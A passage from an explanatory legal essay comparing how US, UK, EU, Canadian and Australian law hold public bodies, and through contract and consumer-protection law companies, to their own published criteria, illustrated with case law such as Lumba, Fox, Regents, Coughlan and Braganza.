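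FDA guidance would normally fail this test because it is expressly non-binding. But a company could argue that the FDA must follow its own regulation on when employees may depart from guidance. The company would still have to persuade a court that the regulation protects companies and doesn't just manage staff.

Courts disagree most sharply about HALLEX, the manual on hearings and appeals published by the Social Security Administration, which pays US retirement and disability benefits. In *Newton v. Apfel* (2000), the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas and other states, accepted that HALLEX lacks the force of law but held that a decision cannot stand if a breach of the manual harms the claimant. In *Moore v. Apfel* (2000), the Ninth Circuit, whose territory includes California, held that HALLEX is purely internal and that courts will not review alleged breaches of it. Whether a claimant can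 challenge a breach in court could therefore depend on where they live.

Each side can cite the Supreme Court. The Fifth Circuit relied on the statement in *Morton v. Ruiz* that agencies must follow their own procedures "where the rights of individuals are affected". The Ninth Circuit's view is closer to *Schweiker v. Hansen* (1981). In that case, an official wrongly told a woman that she was not eligible for a benefit and did not advise her to apply in writing, although an internal manual instructed officials to do so. The Court held that the manual had no legal force.

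The two Supreme Court decisions are easier to reconcile than the appeals courts' positions suggest. In *Hansen*, Congress had made a written application a condition of the benefit, so paying the woman for the earlier period would have overridden a statute. The Ruizes, by contrast, asked for something Congress had already provided, and a person complaining about HALLEX usually asks only for another hearing. On this reading, the Fifth Circuit has the better argument where the manual gives claimants a real procedural protection and the breach caused some harm. But the Court in *Hansen* described the manual in broad terms, and courts outside the Fifth Circuit are entitled to apply that description as written.

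### Published policy in the United Kingdom

British courts are less concerned with whether a text is a regulation or a policy. In *R (Lumba) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2011), the UK Supreme Court applied the rule that a public body must follow its published policy unless it has a good reason not to.

Walumba Lumba and Kadian Mighty were foreign nationals who had finished prison sentences in the United Kingdom. The Home Office kept them in detention while it tried to deport them. Its published policy was to presume in favour of releasing people in their position, but from April 2006 until September 2008 officials secretly applied a policy of detaining nearly all of them. The government could have changed the published policy openly. The Court held, by six to three, that applying a secret and contradictory one was unlawful, so the detention was false imprisonment. Lord Dyson,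 who gave the leading judgment, explained that people need to know the policy to argue that officials should decide in their favour under it.

A claimant does not need to have known about the policy at the time. In *Mandalia v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2015), an Indian student applied to extend his visa and had to prove that he had held enough money for 28 consecutive days. His bank statement covered only 22. The Home Office refused the application without asking for evidence covering the other six, although its instructions told caseworkers to ask for missing evidence when they had reason to believe it existed. The Supreme Court quashed the refusal. It explained that his right to have the policy applied was related to the protection of legitimate expectations but did not depend on it, so it did not matter that he had not known about the instructions.

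The Home Office also disputed the meaning of its instructions, which gave the example of a statement missing from a series. Its lawyers argued that this covered a gap in the middle of a series but not days missing at the beginning. The Court rejected this reading as too narrow and, more importantly for other disputes, treated the meaning of a policy as a question for judges. A department can depart from its policy for a good reason, but it cannot deny the departure by reading its own words unnaturally. The research funder that announced, after complaints, that "score" had always meant a corrected score would face this difficulty in a British court.

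This rule does not cover every document a government publishes. Good Law Project, a campaigning organisation, argued that ministers had broken several government policies by using private email and services such as WhatsApp for official business. In *R (Good Law Project) v Prime Minister* (2022), the Court of Appeal held that the policies created no duty that a court could enforce. They governed how the government ran its own affairs, whereas the policies in Lumba's and Mandalia's cases governed how officials would use their powers over individuals. The distinction resembles the one in *American Farm Lines*, although the courts reached it separately. It leaves a gap in enforcement, because the public has an interest in whether ministers keep records, but there may be no individual who can show that the rules exist for his benefit.

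A British public body can also break the law by following its policy too strictly. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (House of Lords, decided 1970, reported 1971), a ministry had discretion to subsidise industrial equipment and a policy of paying nothing for items costing less than £25. British Oxygen, which had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders costing about £20 each, argued that the ministry had unlawfully fettered its discretion by applying a fixed limit.

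British Oxygen lost. Lord Reid accepted that a ministry handling many applications may develop a policy so precise that it amounts to a rule, as long as it remains willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. The officials had listened to the company. A body that refuses to read representations breaks this requirement, but it is fairly easy to meet, because a body that reads them carefully may still apply its usual limit.

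*British Oxygen* mostly helps applicants who fall outside a policy, who can use it to require the body to consider their special circumstances, while *Lumba* mostly helps those who fall within the policy, who can use it to demand the policy's benefit unless the body shows a good reason for refusing. If the research funder were British and rejected the application that scored 74, it would have to show a good reason. If it rejected one that scored 66, the applicant would have to say what was unusual about her case, and the funder would only have to consider it properly.

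US law is stricter in one respect. Once a court decides that a regulation binds an agency and protects the claimant, a good reason for ignoring the regulation in her case is generally no defence. The agency has to use an exception in the text or amend the regulation. In Service's case, the State Department's lawyers argued that the Secretary had no power to limit his own discretion. The Supreme Court rejected that argument, which is close to one about fettering.

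### What a successful claimant gets

The usual remedy in both countries is for the court to set the decision aside and the public body to decide again. The new decision may be the same as the old one. The Supreme Court warned Accardi that he might win a new hearing and still fail to convince the board. Since 2015, courts in England and Wales have had to refuse a remedy if it is highly likely that the outcome would not have been substantially different without the unlawful conduct, unless there are reasons of exceptional public interest to grant one.

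A fresh decision is still worth having when the body has little room to refuse again. The applicant who scored 74 would be in a good position if the funder's text required it to fund every applicant who scored 70 or above, but in a weak one if her score only made her eligible. If an agency has failed to act at all, a court may order it to act by a certain date.

In detention cases the remedy can be release. US immigration officers sometimes free a person they cannot yet deport, subject to supervision. If they detain him again, a regulation requires them to tell him why and promptly give him an interview to respond. In *Ceesay v. Kurzdorfer* (2025), a federal trial court in western New York found that officers had not followed this regulation when they detained a Gambian man, and ordered his release. The decision does not bind other courts and did not give him a right to remain in the country.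 But he received more than Accardi did, because he was in custody and the regulation set conditions for detaining him.

Damages are harder to obtain. A British court does not award them merely because a public body departed from its policy. The claimant must prove some other wrong that carries compensation, as Lumba and Mighty did with false imprisonment. Even then, each of them received only £1. Compensation is meant to put a person in the position he would have been in without the wrong, and the Court concluded that the Home Office would certainly have detained both men if it had applied its published policy, given the risk that they would reoffend or abscond.

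The Home Office had argued that this meant it had committed no wrong. The majority disagreed, because a person who detains somebody must show that he had lawful authority for the detention that actually took place, not just that he could have detained him lawfully. Three of the justices in the majority would have awarded the men a modest sum to mark the seriousness of what officials had done, but the other three and the dissenters would not. A detainee whom the published policy would have set free, however, can claim compensation for the time he lost.

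## When a public body must give reasons for departing from or changing its criteria

A public body can disappoint people who relied on its published criteria by departing from them in one case or by changing them for everyone. If the research funder with the pass mark of 70 funds applications that scored 71 and 72 but rejects one that scored 74, the rejected applicant will want to know what was different about hers. If the funder raises the mark to 75 for all future rounds, it singles nobody out, but people will ask why 75 is a better mark and what will happen to those who have already spent months on a proposal.

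A good reason for departing from criteria shows how the case differs from others, while a good reason for changing them supports the new criteria. A US agency cannot excuse breaching a regulation that binds it by explaining the breach, so duties to explain matter most for policies, guidance and settled practices.

### Departing in one case

Yueh-Shaio Yang divorced his wife as part of a scheme to get a US visa. In 1978 she travelled from Taiwan to the United States and used $60,000 of his money to obtain a passport in the name of Mary Wong, an American citizen. Yang remarried her under that name and got a visa as a citizen's husband. He repeated the lies when he applied for citizenship in 1982, and in 1985 the couple divorced again so that she could get a visa under her real name.

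When the Immigration and Naturalization Service found out, Yang admitted that it could deport him and asked for a waiver, which the law left to the Attorney General's discretion. The Service had a settled policy of ignoring any fraud an applicant had used to enter the country, however serious. It still refused Yang a waiver because of the sham divorces and the false citizenship application.

The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the refusal in *Immigration and Naturalization Service v. Yueh-Shaio Yang* (1996). Justice Antonin Scalia accepted that an agency with unlimited discretion can restrict itself by announcing and following a general policy, either in a written rule or through a settled run of decisions. A court might then overturn "an irrational departure from that policy (as opposed to an avowed alteration of it)". But Scalia thought the Service had followed its policy and merely taken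 a narrow view of what counted as entry fraud. Because the Service had invented the policy, it could define its limits "within reason", and it was rational to treat a pattern of fraud more severely than a single lie.

Under the decision, an agency can defend an unexpected result by giving a rational ground for treating the case differently, or by arguing that the policy never covered the case. The second defence is harder in Britain, where judges decide for themselves what a policy means, as they did in Mandalia's case. Both defences are weakest when two people with the same facts get different results and the agency doesn't explain why. The lawyer Norton Tooby cites a 1984 appeals court decision holding that an agency may not "unaccountably" rely on considerations it had previously disregarded.

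### Changing the criteria for everyone

US law bans indecent language on radio and television between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which enforces the ban, used to take no action over a single swear word said only for emphasis. It dropped that policy in 2004, after the singer Bono swore at the Golden Globe awards. It then applied the new policy to two live Fox broadcasts from 2002 and 2003, in which Cher and Nicole Richie had sworn, though it imposed no penalty.

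In *Federal Communications Commission v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), the Supreme Court held, five to four, that an agency changing its policy does not have to persuade a court that its new reasons are better than its old ones. An appeals court had required more, faulting the FCC for not showing why its original reasons no longer held and why the new policy was at least as good as the old one. Under the Supreme Court's ruling, an agency must show that it knows it is changing its policy. The statute must permit the new policy, and the agency must have good reasons for it and believe it to be better. A deliberate change is enough evidence of that belief.

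The FCC passed this test. It openly declared its earlier rulings "no longer good law". It also explained that a swear word offends because of its sexual meaning even when someone uses it for emphasis, that a blanket exemption would probably lead to more swearing, and that broadcasters could now bleep out words more easily. It had no data on whether isolated swear words harm children, but the majority did not expect any because nobody could run a study that deliberately exposed some children to swearing for years. An agency that ignores data it could easily collect is in a weaker position.

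Scalia, again writing for the majority, identified two situations in which an agency must explain a change of policy more fully. The first is when the new policy rests on findings of fact that contradict those behind the old one. If the funder set the mark at 70 because a study showed that weaker applications rarely produced useful research, and now lowers it to 60, it must address the study. The second is when people have relied heavily on the old policy.

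Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, thought an agency should also have to explain why it had changed its mind. That requirement matters most when a new government inherits a policy and the facts have stayed the same. Under the majority's test, new officials may weigh the same facts differently as long as they say so. That suits elected government, but a published policy may then last only while officials who support it are in office.

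An agency with good reasons for changing a policy cannot always apply the new policy to past conduct. When Fox's case returned to the Supreme Court, the Court set aside the FCC's orders because the broadcasters lacked fair notice of the new policy at the time Cher and Richie spoke (*567 U.S. 239* (2012)).

### When people have relied on the old policy

Service advisers sell repairs and maintenance at car dealerships. From 1978 the US Department of Labor treated them as exempt from overtime pay, and dealerships negotiated pay on that basis. In 2008 the department proposed to write the exemption into a regulation, but the regulation it issued in 2011 removed the exemption.

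The department met the first requirement in *Fox*, awareness of the change, by acknowledging its earlier position. It also noted that the industry had relied on that position. But its explanation for the change was, in effect, that the statute did not include service advisers and that its new reading was reasonable. It did not explain why the exemption should cover employees who sell cars but not those who sell services. In *Encino Motorcars, LLC v. Navarro* (2016), the Supreme Court held that this explanation was inadequate after decades of reliance, though one so brief might be enough in other circumstances.

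The regulation therefore lost the deference that courts then gave to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, and the appeals court had to interpret the statute without deferring to the agency. The Supreme Court ended that kind of deference in 2024, so a challenger today would ask a court to set the regulation aside.

In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), many more people had relied on the policy. DACA, a programme begun in 2012, gave some 700,000 people who had come to the country unlawfully as children renewable two-year protection from deportation and allowed them to work. Elaine Duke, the acting head of the department, ended the programme in 2017 because the Attorney General had concluded that it was unlawful. The Supreme Court held by five to four that her decision was arbitrary. Chief Justice John Roberts said that the wisdom of ending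 DACA was "none of our concern" (Education Week, 2020).

The Court found two gaps in Duke's reasoning. The Attorney General had objected mainly to the benefits that came with the programme, such as permission to work, but Duke had not considered withdrawing those while continuing to protect people from deportation. She had also not considered that recipients, relying on the programme, had enrolled in degrees, started businesses and bought homes. The government replied that the programme's founding memorandum expressly conferred no rights, so nobody was entitled to rely on it. Roberts accepted that this might weaken the claim of reliance, but held that the department had to weigh that point itself when it made the decision.

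Even where a disclaimer stops a policy from binding an agency, the agency must still consider people who relied on the policy, though it may decide against them. If the funder raises its mark to 75, it should consider whether to exempt applicants who have already submitted, and explain its decision.

### The e-cigarette applications

In a more recent dispute, applicants complained that the FDA had judged them by different criteria from those in its guidance. A 2009 statute prohibits companies from selling a new tobacco product unless the FDA finds that the sale would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". The FDA extended this rule to e-cigarettes in 2016, and a court set 9 September 2020 as the deadline for applications. More than 500 companies applied to sell over 6.5 million products. Two of the applicants, Triton and Vapetasia, made flavoured liquids for refillable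 devices.

The FDA refused both companies in 2021. The Fifth Circuit found in their favour, calling what the FDA had done a "regulatory switcheroo" (quoted in Amy Howe, *Court tosses out lower-court ruling against FDA in flavored vape dispute*). In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed on three of the four alleged switches and sent the case back on the fourth. The Court first asked whether the agency had changed its position, and would apply the requirements in *Fox* only if it had.

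The companies' main complaint was about scientific evidence. The FDA had said in a 2018 slide that "no specific studies" were required, and in 2019 guidance it offered to consider alternatives to long-term studies, including reviews of published research. Yet it refused the companies because they had supplied no randomised trial, no study following the same people over time, and no other evidence that was equally "reliable and robust". Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the Court, found no inconsistency, because the FDA had never said what evidence would be enough and had warned that literature reviews were "a less robust form of support". The companies' own review concluded that there was too little evidence to say whether flavours help smokers to quit. Vapetasia also submitted a survey in which 83% of respondents said e-cigarettes had helped them stop smoking, but the FDA found that the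 survey was not adequately tied to Vapetasia's products.

The companies' best evidence of a hidden change was an internal memorandum of 9 July 2021, in which FDA staff wrote that the lack of a trial or long-term cohort study would be a "fatal flaw", likely to lead to refusal. A second memorandum, on 17 August, allowed other robust evidence, but the FDA withdrew it eight days later, just before refusing the companies' applications. The companies argued that the FDA had secretly kept using the stricter test. The FDA told the Court that neither memorandum had played any part in its decisions. Courts presume that officials act properly unless a challenger makes a strong showing of bad faith, which the companies could not do. At least in the United States, a person who suspects that an agency is applying secret criteria therefore needs more evidence than a suggestive internal memorandum.

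The second alleged switch was about comparisons between flavours. The FDA refused the applications because they did not show that sweet flavours helped adult smokers more than tobacco flavour did. It had never asked for that exact comparison, and had let applicants choose what to compare their products with if they could justify the choice. Alito nevertheless thought the requirement was a "natural consequence" of earlier guidance, in which the FDA had recommended comparisons between products and expressed concern about sweet flavours attracting the young. He also pointed out that the companies had tried to compare flavours in their applications, which suggested they had understood what the FDA wanted.

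The third was about the type of device. In 2020 the FDA said it would focus enforcement on flavoured cartridges, which the companies did not sell. But it had also listed any product likely to attract minors as a priority, and had not promised to exempt refillable devices. The Court added that even if the FDA had changed its position, it had a good reason, because survey data showed young people moving from flavoured cartridges to flavoured disposables. The companies also had not relied on the old position in the way car dealers had, since they had at most formed a belief about how the FDA would use its discretion.

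The FDA had no such answer on marketing plans. It had told applicants that their plans for keeping products away from children were "critical", but then did not evaluate them "for the sake of efficiency". It no longer disputed that this was an error, but argued that it was harmless because the agency had later refused other companies with practically identical plans.

The Fifth Circuit had held that an agency's error is harmless only if the law would have required the same decision anyway. The Supreme Court thought this too strict, because sending a case back is also pointless when the error clearly had no bearing on the procedure or the result. But it also doubted the FDA's argument, because a strong possibility that an agency would decide the same way again does not normally save a decision that rests on a bad reason. The Court left the Fifth Circuit to apply the right standard, and on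 21 April 2025, in *No. 24-474*, it ordered reconsideration of a second judgment against the FDA.

The Court also left open whether its rules on changes of position apply to non-binding guidance. Both sides had assumed that they do, so Alito did too. He noted that the Court had applied them to a policy statement in *Regents*, but that this statement had set up a process much like deciding individual cases.

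The ruling makes agencies with vague criteria harder to challenge. Alito described the FDA as "unable or unwilling" to say clearly what applicants would have to provide, and the agency won largely because of that lack of clarity. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who joined his opinion, rejected the description and thought the agency had reasonably given applicants some flexibility. On either view, a challenger must show that the decision contradicts a specific earlier commitment. The FDA's use of the word "critical" came close to such a commitment, but its offer to consider various kinds of evidence did not.

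### Legitimate expectation in Britain

British judges have dealt with broken promises and changed policies mainly through the doctrine of legitimate expectation. The claimant usually has to show a clear and unqualified promise or an established practice. The expectation may be of a procedure, such as a hearing or consultation (a procedural expectation), or of the benefit itself (a substantive expectation).

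*Attorney General of Hong Kong v Ng Yuen Shiu* (1983) concerned a promise about procedure. In 1980 the Hong Kong government announced that it would interview illegal immigrants from Macau and treat each case on its merits. Ng, who had entered from Macau and become part-owner of a small factory, came forward. Officials ordered his removal without letting him explain why he should stay. The Privy Council, the court in London that hears final appeals from some Commonwealth countries and British territories, quashed the order. It held that an authority that promises a procedure must follow it, unless doing so would conflict with its statutory duty. The government could still remove Ng after a fair hearing.

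In 1993 a health authority persuaded Pamela Coughlan, who was severely disabled, and a few other patients to move to Mardon House by promising that they could live there for as long as they chose. Five years later it decided to close the building because of the cost. In *R v North and East Devon Health Authority, ex parte Coughlan* (1999), the Court of Appeal held that the authority could not break its promise without an overriding public interest, and that saving money was not enough.

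The Court of Appeal distinguished three situations in *Coughlan*. In the first, an authority need only take its earlier policy into account before changing it, and a court will intervene only if the change is irrational. In the second, the authority has promised consultation, and the court itself decides whether there was a good enough reason not to consult. In the third, the authority has promised a substantive benefit, and the court weighs the unfairness of breaking the promise against the public interest. The court expected most cases of the third kind to involve one person or a small group, because such a promise resembles a contract. A complaint that the funder had raised its general pass mark would usually fall into the first category, while a complaint from someone with a letter guaranteeing her three years of funding might fall into the third.

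A court may protect a substantive expectation without ordering the authority to fulfil it. Newham, a London council, promised some homeless families permanent housing within 18 months because it mistakenly believed the law required this. When it learned otherwise, it ignored the promise. In *R (Bibi) v Newham London Borough Council* (2001), the Court of Appeal held that ignoring the promise was unlawful, even though the families had not changed their plans because of it. Because housing these families at once would have put them ahead of others in need, the court told the council to reconsider with the promise in mind and, if it still refused, to give reasons that a court could test.

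The requirement of a "good reason" for breaking a promise or departing from a practice comes from *Nadarajah v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2005). Lord Justice Laws proposed that a public body has a good reason only if it has a legal duty to act differently or if the departure is a proportionate response to a legitimate public aim. A response is proportionate if it does no more harm to the person affected than the aim justifies. The asylum seeker lost, and Laws did not need this test to decide the case, but later judges have often used it. The test is stricter for a British body than the *Fox* test is for a US agency, which can succeed with rational reasons even if a court finds them unconvincing.

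The authority has to prove its justification. In 1995 the government of Trinidad and Tobago persuaded minibus owners in Port of Spain to move to a terminal owned by a competing state bus company, and promised that the company would not control them. Later regulations gave the company control of the terminal, and the company charged the owners to use it. In *Paponette v Attorney General of Trinidad and Tobago* (2010), a majority of the Privy Council held that once the owners had proved the promise, the government had to identify the overriding public interest and produce evidence of it. The government had produced none, and the judges refused to guess. This division of the burden is sensible because the authority knows why it acted, while the claimant may not.

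### The European Union, Canada and Australia

The European Commission fined a group of companies for running a cartel in heating pipes. It calculated the fines under guidelines it published after the cartel ended, and the companies objected. In *Dansk Rørindustri v Commission* (2005), the EU's Court of Justice explained that such guidelines are not rules of law, but the Commission limits its own discretion by publishing them and announcing that it will apply them. It may not depart from them in an individual case without reasons that are compatible with equal treatment. The companies still lost, because they should have foreseen that the Commission might change its method and raise fines. The ruling therefore leaves the Commission fairly free to revise its method for everyone.

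In *Canada (Minister of Citizenship and Immigration) v Vavilov* (2019), Canada's Supreme Court said that a decision-maker who departs from a longstanding practice or an established line of internal decisions must explain the departure in its reasons. If it does not, a court will find the decision unreasonable. The judges set out this rule while restating how courts should review official decisions generally. An official had cancelled the citizenship certificate of Alexander Vavilov, who was born in Toronto to Russian spies, and he won because the official's reading of the citizenship statute was unreasonable. Canadian courts do not protect substantive expectations as the English court did for Coughlan, but a person denied a benefit that others routinely receive can at least insist on a proper explanation.

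Australia gives the least protection of these systems. In *Re Minister for Immigration and Multicultural Affairs; Ex parte Lam* (2003), the immigration department was considering cancelling Lam's visa after his conviction for drug offences. It asked him for the contact details of the woman caring for his children, saying it wanted to contact her, but it never did, and the minister cancelled the visa. The High Court, Australia's highest court, unanimously rejected Lam's claim. The judges saw no practical injustice, because he had already submitted a statement from her and the broken promise had not deprived him of any chance to put his case.

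Two of the judges also criticised *Coughlan* because Australia's constitution separates judicial from executive power. In their view, a judge who decides whether a public interest is strong enough to override a promise is doing the executive's work. This point was not necessary to the result, but Australian law has continued to treat expectations as a matter of fair procedure. If an Australian funder promised a grant and then refused it, the applicant could complain that the funder had not heard her or had broken a statute, but the promise itself would not entitle her to the money. Australia also has no general common-law duty to give reasons, although statutes impose one on many decision-makers.

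### Reasons invented after the event

A public body that gave no reasons for a decision, or bad ones, often has better ones by the time the case reaches court. US courts have refused to consider these later reasons since *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), in which the Securities and Exchange Commission tried to defend an order on a ground it first raised in litigation. Congress had given the choice to the Commission, so a judge who upheld the order on a new ground would have been making the Commission's decision for it. Under the same rule, the Supreme Court in *Encino* could not supply its own justification for the overtime regulation.

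There are also practical arguments for the rule. A person who learns the real reason only in court could not respond to it when a response might have changed the decision. If an agency may keep giving new reasons, a challenger who defeats one then faces another. A reason written to defend a decision already made is also poor evidence of why the agency made it.

In *Regents*, the new reasons came from the head of the department. After a lower court found Duke's explanation inadequate, her successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, issued a memorandum that defended the end of DACA on further grounds. The majority ignored the new grounds. It held that an agency may either explain its original reasons more fully or make a new decision and defend that. Nielsen had chosen to explain the original decision, so she was limited to Duke's reasons. As Oyez's *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University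 of California* records, Justice Brett Kavanaugh objected that her memorandum explained the decision reasonably and that the Court should have considered it. His objection has some force, because an official with power over the policy had adopted these reasons. But the majority's rule still allows her to make a new decision openly, and it stops an agency from presenting new reasons as its original ones.

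English courts are a little more flexible. In *R v Westminster City Council, ex parte Ermakov* (1996), a council told a homeless man that it was not satisfied that relatives had harassed him in Greece, where he had been living. After he went to court, an official swore that he had assumed the harassment was real but thought the man could reasonably have stayed there. The Court of Appeal rejected this new reason. Officials may submit evidence that clarifies their stated reasons or corrects a slip, but not evidence that contradicts them. EU law is similar. The Court of Justice held in *Dansk Rørindustri* that an institution must in principle give its reasons with the decision and cannot supply missing reasons later in court. In *Vavilov*, the Canadian judges refused to let courts substitute their own justification for a flawed one.

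The rule may require a body to repeat its work only to reach the same result, so courts make exceptions for errors that plainly made no difference. This is also why the FDA argued so strongly over which errors count as harmless.

| | What triggers the duty | How strong the reason must be | Whether it must exist at the time | What the court does if it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, departure in one case | A policy that the agency announced and followed, or a settled practice | Rational; no reason excuses breach of a binding regulation | Yes | Usually sets the decision aside and sends it back |
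| United States, change for everyone | A new position inconsistent with the old one; the Supreme Court has not settled whether non-binding guidance counts | Good, but not better than the old reason; fuller where facts conflict or people relied heavily | Yes | Usually sets the change aside and sends it back, unless the error was harmless |
| United Kingdom and Privy Council | A clear promise, or an established policy or practice | Rational for many general changes; an overriding public interest, which the authority must prove, for a protected substantive promise | Usually; later evidence may clarify a reason but not replace it | Sets the decision aside, and occasionally holds the authority to its promise |
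| European Union | Published rules on how an institution will use its discretion | Compatible with equal treatment | Yes, and the institution must in principle state it with the decision | Annuls the decision, wholly or in part |
| Canada | A longstanding practice or established internal decisions | Enough to make the departure reasonable | Yes, normally in the stated reasons | Usually sends the decision back |
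| Australia | Mainly statute; a promise may affect what procedure is fair | No special justification for refusing a promised benefit | Depends on the statute | Intervenes over a broken promise only if it made the procedure unfair |

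## When general law holds a company to its published standards

Companies have no general duty to follow their own policies. The Accardi principle and the duty to give reasons apply to public bodies, and no court will review a company's decision merely because it contradicts the company's published standards. When an injured person sues a company for negligence, US courts usually treat a breach of the company's own safety rules only as evidence of carelessness, so the jury may still find that the company took reasonable care.

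A claimant therefore needs a specific legal basis for a claim. Contract law covers people who made a bargain with the company, laws against deception cover those it misled, and securities law covers investors. In the European Union, a statute also protects users of online platforms. Someone who belongs to none of these groups will usually have no claim, however obvious it is that the company departed from its standards.

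### Contract

A claimant can enforce a published statement as a contract only by showing that the company made a definite promise and got something in return. The promise can be to the whole world. In *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Company* (1892), an English manufacturer had advertised that it would pay £100 to anyone who caught influenza after using its smoke ball three times a day for two weeks, and that it had deposited £1,000 with a bank to show its sincerity. Mrs Carlill used the ball as directed, caught influenza and won her £100. The Court of Appeal held that the advertisement was an offer, that she had accepted it by using the ball, and that the deposit showed the company meant it.

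Most published criteria do not require readers to do anything, so readers perform no act that could count as accepting a contract. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Northwest Airlines gave passenger records to NASA, the US space agency, although the privacy policy on the airline's website said that it shared only what hotels and other firms needed to complete a booking. In 2004 a federal trial court in Minnesota dismissed the passengers' contract claim. The court regarded the policy as a general statement rather than a promise, and the passengers did not allege that they had read it.

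Employees have had more success in holding companies to their published standards. The best-known US case on staff handbooks is the New Jersey Supreme Court's *Woolley v. Hoffmann-La Roche, Inc.* (1985). Richard Woolley, an engineer at the drug company, had no written employment contract, but soon after he started work he received a personnel manual. The manual said the company's policy was to keep employees who worked "efficiently and effectively", as far as its needs allowed, and listed steps for managers to consider before dismissing a poor performer. When the company dismissed him in 1978, he argued that the manual allowed this only for good cause and after the procedure had been followed.

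The company replied that the manual only expressed its "philosophy". The court held that a jury could find it to be an offer, which employees accepted by continuing to work when they were free to leave. Unlike the airline's passengers, Woolley did not have to prove that he had relied on the text, because the court presumed reliance. The court focused on how employees would reasonably understand a carefully prepared document that covered the whole workforce and dealt with job security. The New Jersey Courts' model instructions now tell juries to consider, among other things, how definite and comprehensive the dismissal policy is and whether it applies to all classes of employee.

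An employer can defeat such a claim with a prominent disclaimer. The New Jersey judges explained that it should say the manual contains no promises and the employer remains free to dismiss anyone with or without good cause. Such disclaimers are now common in US handbooks, which supports the prediction that organisations facing enforcement will keep publishing criteria but make them less binding. The disclaimers also give employees more accurate information than Woolley had.

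A company may be able to end a policy even if it is binding. In 1986 the telephone company Pacific Bell told its managers that it would find them other management posts if it eliminated their jobs. It said it would maintain this policy "so long as" no change materially affected its business plan. In 1990 it warned them that the policy might not survive, and in October 1991 it announced that the policy would end the following April. It later laid off some of the managers, who sued. Pacific Bell chose not to argue that such a change had happened, and claimed that it could withdraw the policy anyway.

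In *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), the California Supreme Court accepted that claim by four votes to three. Pacific Bell had to follow the policy while it was in force. But an employer may end a policy of indefinite duration after a reasonable time and on reasonable notice, as long as it does not take away benefits employees have already earned, such as pensions. The majority thought the condition about the business plan was too vague to determine how long the policy would last.

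Chief Justice Ronald George, dissenting, pointed out that Pacific Bell had told its managers that the condition referred to "a serious financial situation" and was not meant as an "easy out". He argued that the majority had made a promise of job security worthless in a downturn, when employees would most need it. His reading of the text seems better, since the company itself had treated the condition as testable. Some states also side with him on the wider issue. Arizona's highest court held in 1999 that an employer cannot withdraw a handbook promise that has become part of the contract unless the employee agrees and gets something in return.

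*Asmus* matters beyond employment because companies often state both their criteria and when they will change them. A court that follows the majority might not enforce a vague condition on when a company can change its criteria. A company that wants to restrict its own power to change them should name a fixed date or an event that an outsider could verify.

### When the contract leaves the judgement to the company

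Many contracts let one party decide whether a test has been met. In May 2009 Renford Braganza, the chief engineer of a BP oil tanker, disappeared in the mid-North Atlantic. Under his contract, his widow would receive no death benefit if "in the opinion of the Company" he had died through his own wilful act. A BP team investigating how to improve the company's safety systems concluded that suicide was the most likely explanation. The manager responsible for the benefit adopted this conclusion without making his own inquiries, and refused to pay.

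Mr Braganza's widow won US$230,265 in the UK Supreme Court's *Braganza v BP Shipping Limited* (2015). Lady Hale observed that a party to a contract has a conflict of interest when it decides a question that affects both sides, so courts imply a term that it must decide honestly and rationally. She borrowed the test of rationality from cases about public bodies. The decision-maker must consider what is obviously relevant, ignore what is irrelevant, and not reach a result so unreasonable that no sensible person could have reached it. The court does not ask what it would have decided itself.

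BP failed the part of the test about process. Suicide is inherently unlikely, so the manager needed strong evidence, but he had only what Lady Hale called "straws in the wind". Nobody had asked Mrs Braganza about the emails that the team took as signs of distress. The manager also had not considered that her husband might have gone on deck to check the weather before a repair planned for that morning. According to the UK Supreme Court's summary, the two dissenting judges accepted that courts should review such decisions much as they review those of public bodies, but thought BP's evidence was good enough.

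The decision has had less effect on commercial contracts than many lawyers expected. The law firm Travers Smith reviewed the case law ten years later and found that successful challenges were rare. Courts do not apply the test to an absolute right, such as a bank's right to call in a loan on three months' notice. In a case about a US$250 million financing between an oil company and an investment bank, the judge refused to examine the decision-making process. A company may also put its own interests first. Claimants do sometimes win, as in a 2017 case where a board relied on a technicality to refuse people shares under an option agreement.

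AI developers' safety frameworks often leave decisions to the developer's judgement, as BP's contract did, for instance by allowing whatever security the developer considers adequate. If a customer's contract incorporated the framework, an English court could ask whether the developer had made that assessment rationally. Without a contract, there is no implied term requiring a rational assessment, and the public has no equivalent right to one.

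Members of clubs, trade bodies and professional associations can usually sue to enforce the rules because the rules form a contract among them. In *Lee v Showmen's Guild of Great Britain* (1952), a committee of fairground operators fined a member £100 for "unfair competition" in a dispute over a pitch, and the guild treated him as expelled when he did not pay. The Court of Appeal held that nothing he had done could be unfair competition under the rules, so the fine and the expulsion were void. As in Mandalia's case against the Home Office, the judges decided for themselves what the text meant. Outsiders generally cannot enforce an association's rules in this way, even if its decisions affect them.

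### Deception

Laws against deception can apply even where there is no contract. Under the Federal Trade Commission Act, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against "unfair or deceptive" commercial practices. According to the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC presumes that express claims and claims about safety are likely to have that effect. It does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive. Consumers cannot sue under the Act, so they depend on the FTC to enforce it.

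Since the late 1990s the FTC has used this power against companies that broke their own privacy policies. In 2001 an employee of the drug company Eli Lilly messaged subscribers of an email reminder service for patients and accidentally revealed all 669 addresses to every recipient. The FTC alleged that the company's privacy promises were deceptive because it had not trained and supervised its staff well enough to keep them. A company therefore cannot defend itself just by showing that the departure was an accident.

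Gateway Learning, which sold the *Hooked on Phonics* reading course, promised not to share customers' personal information without their consent. It rented the information to marketers anyway, then rewrote its policy to allow this. In 2004 the FTC alleged that the original promise was false and that it was unfair to apply the new policy to information collected under the old one. Gateway gave up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals. In the FTC's view, a company can change its criteria for the future but cannot use the change to escape a promise that customers have already acted on. This position is stricter than *Asmus*, but no court ruled on it because Gateway settled, as most companies do in these cases.

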